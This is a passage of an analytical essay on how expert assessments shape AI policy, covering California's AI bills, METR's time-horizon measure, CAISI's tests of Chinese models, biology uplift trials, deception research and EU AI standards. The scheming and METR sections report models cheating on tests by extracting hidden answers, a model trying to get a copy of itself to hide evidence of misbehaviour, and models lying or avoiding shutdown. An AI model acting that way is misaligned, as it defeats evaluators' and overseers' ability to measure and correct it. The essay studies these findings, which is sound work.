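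Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment testing whether people change their minds about AI policy when told how far AI experts agree. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came fairly close in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), though they did not tell participants how many experts agreed. In their three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This weakens the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other worries, at least among the public.

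*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. Before it started, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5 per cent. Their responses can't show how an undecided person would react, let alone a busy official.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on officials, who matter most here. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of their views, which is a useful start. The best evidence on how officials respond to research comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Their towns became 10 percentage points more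 likely to send such letters. So officials do sometimes act on evidence when someone shows it to them. They may be less willing to act on evidence for a rule that delays an AI model, because such a rule angers powerful companies, while a reminder letter is cheap and raises money.

### Two bills in California

California offers the nearest thing to a real-world comparison. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, while prominent experts publicly disagreed about it. Exactly a year later, he signed another AI safety bill by Wiener, after a group of experts he had asked for advice agreed on a report.

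Experts disagreed about the effects of the earlier bill, SB 1047, as well as the size of the risk from AI. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, supported it. Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, also among the best known, argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and would hurt universities and open-source projects. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology.

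Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Ng and other critics had made similar points. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so the split among experts may not have decided the matter. The veto still fits Haas's expectation that politics settles the issue when experts are divided.

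On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop AI rules, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Bommasani became one of their lead writers. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. They took no side on any bill, but warned that without proper safeguards AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. They mainly advised the state to require companies to reveal more and give outsiders ways to check it.

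Wiener had introduced SB 53 that winter as a much smaller bill. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he expanded it and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Companies write, follow and publish them | More openness about safety practices | Large developers publish and follow them |
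| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | A state reporting system | Report to the emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Coverage | Computing power and training cost | Don't rely on computing power alone | Computing power, with the strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
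| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Yes | Not recommended | No |

The report clearly influenced the law's text. In the opening findings, lawmakers praise the working group by name and repeat some of its principles almost word for word. This is close to the copied sentence that researchers look for as proof of influence, although legislative findings don't oblige anyone to do anything.

The binding parts of SB 53 are harder to attribute to the experts. The bill already protected whistleblowers before they published even their draft, so the claim that they caused that provision fails the hoop test. Requirements for safety plans and incident reports were added after the final report, but SB 1047 had already contained both. The experts probably helped to revive these ideas and made them easier for Newsom to accept. It must have helped that Li, a leading opponent of SB 1047, had endorsed similar ideas.

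Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any report, because it required less of AI companies. It dropped the duty to prevent catastrophes, the shutdown requirement and the audits, and capped fines at $1 million per violation. These changes gave a governor worried about driving AI companies out of the state far less reason to object.

The companies' positions had also changed. In 2024 Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Several large developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asked its signatories for similar documents from the summer of 2025. For those companies, much of SB 53 required what they had already promised to do. OpenAI still resisted in part, lobbying Newsom in August 2025 to let companies satisfy the state's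 requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

With only two bills, and so much changing between them, nobody can say how much each explanation contributed. But the experts agreed on all their recommendations and only some became law, so their agreement can't explain which ones did. Those that became law were mostly ones that large companies had already accepted in some form. The group also recommended independent evaluation and legal protection for the researchers who do it. Wiener's July version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, and the law gives outside researchers no such protection. The demands each recommendation would have placed on companies better explain which ones became law.

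## Which assessments are contested, and why

A company that dislikes a proposed rule can attack the rule or the evidence behind it. A statistician with no stake in the rule may criticize the same evidence because the sample was too small. An official who hears both complaints has trouble telling whether the assessment is weak or just inconvenient for the company.

Four AI assessments have raised this difficulty: METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, CAISI's tests of Chinese models, studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, and tests for deception. A fifth, an audit of a popular coding test, exposed serious flaws but caused much less argument.

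### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them too. It takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of a task, or relies on an estimate if it has no such times. Then it fits a curve to the model's results:

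*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, a model would have an 80 per cent chance at a one-hour task and a 33 per cent chance at an eight-hour one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for four hours. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

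According to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart to see whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The UN panel cited a similar estimate of how fast time horizons double. Philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, though AI companies give it free computing credits. The chart made METR famous, so it also has a reputation to protect.

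The measurement is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The enlarged set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The change also shortened the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Some reasonable choices made a bigger difference than the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this improved the model's record. The curve no longer had to allow for odd failures on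 easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply.

METR's published range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

The difficulties worsened in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

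| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but because METR relied on the trend to judge Sol, it can't also use Sol as new evidence for the trend.

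### The argument over the trend

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed case against the measure. In METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the "messier" half of the tasks, the half most like real work. METR found many of its human testers through its staff's professional contacts. Witkin estimates that the testers made about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, so slow workers could earn more, but it also offered bonuses for speed. On some issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

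If people with the right experience finished every task ten times faster, all the horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors in the human times probably vary with task length. Experience may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one, in which case horizons have grown more slowly than METR estimates. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this possibility because METR treats the human times as fixed when calculating them.

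One of the chart's main authors at METR replied to critics in January 2026, before the March correction. He agreed that people overstate the measure's precision, and said that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. But he stood by the long-run trend. He argued that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would have a limited effect.

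Rough arithmetic supports him. If METR has overstated the length of its longest tasks tenfold, its shortest not at all, and those in between in proportion, the true lengths span a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings instead of 13. The doubling time would then be a little over nine months instead of seven. That difference would matter to a forecaster, but progress would still be rapid.

Claims about recent acceleration are less certain, because they depend on the long tasks whose lengths METR mostly estimated. The METR author acknowledged that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had raised this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), also gives reason for caution. It reanalyses results for 26 AI systems and finds that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise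 from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

Critics also doubt that the trend extends beyond METR's kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields and reported similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed widely. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that many of the human completion times in those fields were also guesses, and that the tasks were just as unrealistic.

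Records of real work now offer a better check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

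But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows rapid improvement. Agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the success rate keeps rising at the same pace as tasks get shorter, OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon in October was a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

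METR now accepts some of its critics' points but still defends the trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in their full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The two sides now agree that AI is better at work a computer can mark than at work that needs judgement, but they still disagree about how much the chart shows about the second kind.

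### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The American models did especially well in software engineering and cybersecurity, where they solved over 20 per cent more tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

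Critics accuse this work of national bias. CAISI's mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported that the evaluation called Chinese models "adversary AI", a label that no benchmark can establish. The choice of measures also affected the result. Adoption, for example, indicates commercial success, not safety.

How much more propaganda DeepSeek's models appear to repeat than American ones depends on how the results are presented. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 12 per cent of its Chinese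 answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The fourfold figure is therefore fair for the Chinese answers, but the difference in English was only about twofold, which is the more relevant figure for an American company choosing a model for English-speaking customers.

CAISI's finding on cost also depended on which models it compared. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost about 35 per cent less, once testers had counted repeated attempts and other extras. That result is useful because list prices can mislead, but a larger American model might have cost more than V3.1.

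CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, counts somewhat against the charge of bias. CAISI found the model highly censored in Chinese and weaker than leading American models at software and cyber tasks. But it also said that Kimi had improved on earlier open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese products would have had little reason to say so. Any bias probably shows more in what CAISI chooses to measure and how it describes the results than in the scores.

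Because these models are open-weight, a sceptic can download them and repeat many of the tests. UK AISI is well placed to do this, since Britain has less to gain from a bad result for DeepSeek. A fair comparison would put Chinese, American and European open-weight models through the same tests. If all of them were easy to misuse, the danger would come from releasing weights, not from China. CAISI's comparison included only one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which is not enough to tell whether this is the case.

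The argument has become harder to settle since June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders can't tell whether a test is biased unless its method and scores are published.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

AI models outperform human experts on some written biology tests, including ones on planning and troubleshooting experiments. Many people have inferred from this that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also requires hands-on skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

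*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the inference in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that imitate the process of building a virus from genetic material. On the main measure, completing the core of the process, 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

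The researchers did find hints of a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The difference was largest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a reduction, to 2.62.

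Sceptics can reasonably say that models with excellent scores on written tests did not turn novices into competent virologists in this trial. People who worry about misuse can reply that only four or five people in each group completed the process. A trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and an attacker could have more training, money and time than the volunteers.

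Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards to models without claiming to have proved that those models would help a novice cause a disaster. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The trial and the companies' decisions don't contradict each other. The researchers asked whether they could detect a benefit, while the companies asked whether they could rule one out, and a small study can easily do neither. The remaining dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof. Extra safeguards are costly for developers and cause models to refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, while weak safeguards could lead to deaths.

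The UN panel still couldn't answer the question with confidence in July 2026, and in November CAISI was asking for comments on how to measure uplift. Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but it would take another laboratory, another large group of volunteers and several months, and developers might replace the models again in that time.

### What counts as scheming

To test for deception, researchers typically give a model a goal, put it in a situation where deceit would help, and read what it writes. Some models have lied or tried to avoid being shut down. Evaluators and campaigners cite these results as early evidence that AI systems may hide their aims from the people who run them.

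In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), twelve researchers at UK AISI objected to how the field was drawing this conclusion and compared the field to the ape-language research of the 1970s. The best-known chimpanzee in that research, Nim Chimpsky, seemed to be making sentences until his trainers studied the recordings and found that he was often copying their signs.

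Summerfield and colleagues identified three faults that scheming research should avoid: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory. A single transcript of a plotting model is memorable, but an official can't infer from it how often models plot. With a clear theory, researchers could distinguish scheming from behaviour that has a simpler explanation. If researchers prompt a model to achieve its goal at all costs, for example, it may be following instructions rather than pursuing a secret aim. They can check by removing that instruction and running the test again.

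Defenders of these tests argue that a single demonstration can matter, just as one crash can show that an aircraft has a design fault. They also say that models have since misbehaved without researchers contriving a dramatic scenario. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

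Such evidence partly answers the complaint about anecdotes, since researchers can define cheating and count it. But it doesn't settle whether the models are scheming, which Summerfield and colleagues describe as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A model may cheat on a coding task simply because training rewarded high scores.

METR's interpretation of Sol shows why such disputes can be hard to end. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. This fear is reasonable, but it means good behaviour may not count as evidence of safety. METR says ruling out evasion would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which is more than evaluators usually get.

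The critics worked for UK AISI, not the AI industry, and UK AISI itself warned the prime minister about losing control of AI the following year. They objected that weak studies could discredit a serious question. By late 2026 it was hard to deny that models sometimes deceive people, but researchers still had no agreed way to tell a deceptive act from a lasting aim to deceive.

### A coding test and its audit

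SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI developers cited when advertising their models' coding skills. A model writes a fix for a real fault in a program, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an earlier benchmark. Three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI removed the unsuitable ones.

The experts missed many flawed problems. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that were not in the instructions. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. It stopped using the benchmark and encouraged others to switch to the newer SWE-Bench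 Pro.

At least 16 per cent of the problems in the set are flawed. OpenAI looked only at problems its model struggled with, so it would have missed tests that were too easy to pass. OpenAI was admitting faults in a set it had made itself, and anyone who doubted the audit could read the problems. Both facts weaken the suspicion that it condemned the test because its models had stopped improving on it.

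The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, soon had similar problems. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. Developers lost a convenient number for their announcements, but this didn't force any government to change a policy or any company to delay a model.

### Weak methods or unwelcome conclusions?

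The table compares the five cases. The amount of dispute is a rough judgement, since nobody has counted the objections systematically.

| Assessment | Distance from test to real-world claim | Who bears the cost of acting | Evaluator's stake | Can others repeat it? | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Long: from tidy software tasks to AI progress in general | Developers, if governments slow them down | METR's reputation; free computing credits | Partly: data and code are public, most tasks are not | High |
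| CAISI on Chinese models | Short for coding scores, long for "adversary AI" | Chinese developers and their customers | CAISI's government competes with China | Largely, with downloadable models | Moderate, mainly about framing |
| Biological uplift | Long: from supervised novices to real attackers | Developers and legitimate biologists | Developers judge their own models | Yes, but slowly and at great expense | Moderate |
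| Tests for deception | Long: from one act to a lasting aim | Developers, through delays and extra monitoring | Some researchers' funding depends on the danger | Partly: some models and records are private | High |
| SWE-bench Verified audit | Short: from reading a test to calling it faulty | Almost nobody | OpenAI made the benchmark and competes on it | Yes | Low |

SWE-bench Verified was seriously flawed, yet few people argued over it, so technical weakness can't fully explain why some assessments are contested. SWE-bench Verified's flaws were easy to check. METR's critics would have to find out how long skilled people take over tasks of eight hours or more, which is much harder.

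Even that might not cost very much. At METR's reported rates of $50 to $100 an hour, three attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would cost $31,000 to $234,000 before bonuses. The actual cost would be higher, because many people would fail and suitable experts are hard to find, but it would still be tiny compared with what companies spend on AI.

Political stakes explain some of the pattern. Nobody had much to lose from the coding audit, whereas a finding that Chinese models are insecure affects trade and national pride. But if stakes were the main cause, the sharpest critics would be those with something to lose, and in several of these cases they weren't. METR's own staff found the curve-fitting mistake, Fithian offered a better statistical method, and the main critics of scheming research worked at UK AISI. Companies with more to lose may prefer to lobby in private,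 so published criticism is not a reliable measure of how much they object.

The two explanations are also connected, because people examine an assessment more closely when its conclusion matters, and so find more of its faults. METR's chart might have drawn far fewer critics if investors had never heard of it, even with the same weaknesses.

How far a claim goes beyond what was tested seems to explain disputes better than either weakness or cost. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care in METR's original technical report but attacked the broader claims that METR and others made from it. Naam accepts that the benchmark may be "narrowly correct". Likewise, the accusation that CAISI is biased concerns the label "adversary AI" more than the coding scores, and people disagree about the trial by Hong and colleagues mainly over what it implies for a determined attacker.

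Five chosen cases can't settle the matter, particularly when four were already known as disputes. Unlike the others, the coding audit made a modest claim, threatened nobody and was easy to check. Any of these differences could explain why it drew so little objection. A fairer study would take every assessment that a few evaluators published in a year, have specialists rate the methods without seeing the conclusions, and only then count the objections.

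Researchers could also look for cases in which an assessment's political consequences change but its method doesn't. For example, a legislature might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, which would not change the quality of METR's tasks or curves. If developers who had advertised their high scores then began to criticize the measure, its political consequences would explain their objections better than its method would.

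## Whether laws and technical standards make expert influence last

If a legislature wrote METR's time horizon into law, developers would have a new reason to attack the measure, but ministers would find it harder to ignore. In 2026 American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and it did. They would need votes in Congress to remove a test from a federal statute, and opponents of the change would have time to organise. Some advocates of AI regulation therefore want to put expert bodies, audits and technical standards into law while politicians are interested, so that experts keep their influence after that interest fades.

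Critics doubt that the experts who argued for a law will gain from it. A statute often states a duty in general terms, and a committee then spends years working out the details. The critics expect power to pass to those who can afford to keep sending people to the committee's meetings, usually large companies. Both sides could be right about the same law, because its duties might survive several elections while people other than those experts decide what the duties mean.

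### How a standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such committees. Many of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, education and the workplace. The Act requires companies that provide these systems to manage risks and allow human oversight, for example, but doesn't explain in detail how. Technical standards are supposed to do that, and they acquire legal force in six steps:

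1. The Act sets a duty. Article 17, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, for standards that cover the duty.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend meetings and advise on the law, but don't write the text.
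4. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. A formal vote of the national bodies normally follows.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the duties the standard covers.

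Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but most probably will, because those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The committee's text can still be changed or removed. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a listed standard, the European Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw it.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the route. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October. Providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

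European engineers have written harmonised standards for decades, on matters such as the flammability of toys. Under the AI Act, their standards are also meant to help protect fundamental rights, which raises less technical questions. For example, the Act requires the risk left after precautions to be "acceptable", but how much risk of discrimination is acceptable depends on principled beliefs as well as causal ones. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that commentators have seen here: a committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions by itself, but it may never finish if it waits for everyone with an interest to agree.

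### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages to find out who was doing this work. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others had described as involved. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies (*Bias baked in*, 2025). The group also examined national "mirror" committees, which decide the positions that countries take to JTC 21.

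| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French mirror committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British mirror committee | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |

The JTC 21 figures come from a partial sample. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the group may have found fewer than half of them. The group saw no reason to expect its sample to favor any kind of member, but a consultant looking for clients may be more likely than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

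Companies also gain influence in ways that headcounts don't measure. National delegations have the votes, and a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but can still affect a discussion by choosing when to ask a question or how warmly to support a proposal.

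A few committee members do most of the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, but they have no vote. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, only part of which concerns AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000. These sums pay for a few specialists, who can't attend every European meeting as well as the international meetings where some drafts begin.

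### The reply to the charge of industry dominance

In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. Thirteen months later, it told the European Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, which seems to contradict its earlier statement.

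The two counts may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independents, only 38 per cent of the sample would have counted as industry. The Commission doesn't explain how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many people answered it, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. Knowing who pays the consultants would help to settle the matter, but they don't have to declare their clients.

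The Commission also argues that the committee needs people who build AI systems, because engineers have to be able to apply the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a good reason to admit companies, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which ones are represented, since consultants could name their clients and stay on the committee.

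CEN and CENELEC replied mainly by defending their openness. They pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The organisation for small firms also leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, which represents consumers, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

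Secrecy in standard-setting is harder to defend. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the standards bodies' code of conduct as a safeguard of transparency, but that code bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, which have no legal effect.

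European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho replied in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided that question. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November she asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

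### A fight over an international standard

The best evidence about who prevails on JTC 21 comes from a dispute over EN 18286. ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Its editor, a Microsoft employee, was also the editor for the corresponding work at JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard.

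Other experts objected that ISO 42001 covered how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. ISO 42001 also used "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission later ruled ISO 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

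The large companies had numbers, experience and a finished text, but still didn't get it adopted unchanged, which counts against the claim that they simply get what they want. But the Commission's support mattered, since it could have refused to list the standard. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some people involved suspected that the companies wanted the delay.

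The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explain in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) why companies care so much about international standards committees. Governments hand rule-making to private bodies such as ISO and IEC because these bodies have technical knowledge and can write one rule for many countries. Under world trade rules, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where they can. A company that loses the argument over a standard may have to redesign its products, so it benefits from hearing about a proposal early and influencing it before the text is final.

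Büthe and Mattli found that this advantage depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones, and that a large market alone doesn't secure it. Most European countries have one national body that feeds information to and from ISO and IEC, so their companies hear early and can present a shared position. The United States has many competing bodies, and its companies did worse in product standards. In accounting, where the United States had a single strong standard-setter, Americans did better.

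The theory might therefore predict that European companies would dominate AI standards. They do outnumber American ones among the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified. But American multinationals can also use the European system by joining the national bodies of several countries.

American law can also give legal effect to technical guidance. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The Texas law can stay in force for years, but whoever controls NIST can change the guidance it refers to.

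### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated in October 2026, found that EN 18286 was still the only standard listed.

The dispute over 42001 explains only part of the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. Smith saw a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards that most participants could accept.

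In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to develop the standards faster. They could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. People who rely on the public enquiry because they can't attend meetings had particular reason to worry, since companies could follow the published standard for years before those people's comments changed it.

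In June 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late technical standards as one reason. It also says that member states were late setting up the authorities and procedures to enforce the Act.

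Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) calls the postponement "operational rather than political". That is largely fair, because companies would have faced duties without knowing how to show that they complied. But more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The missing standards gave legislators a respectable reason to grant part of this request, which they might otherwise have refused. Companies therefore gained from the committee's slowness, even if nobody delayed it on purpose.

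### The code of practice

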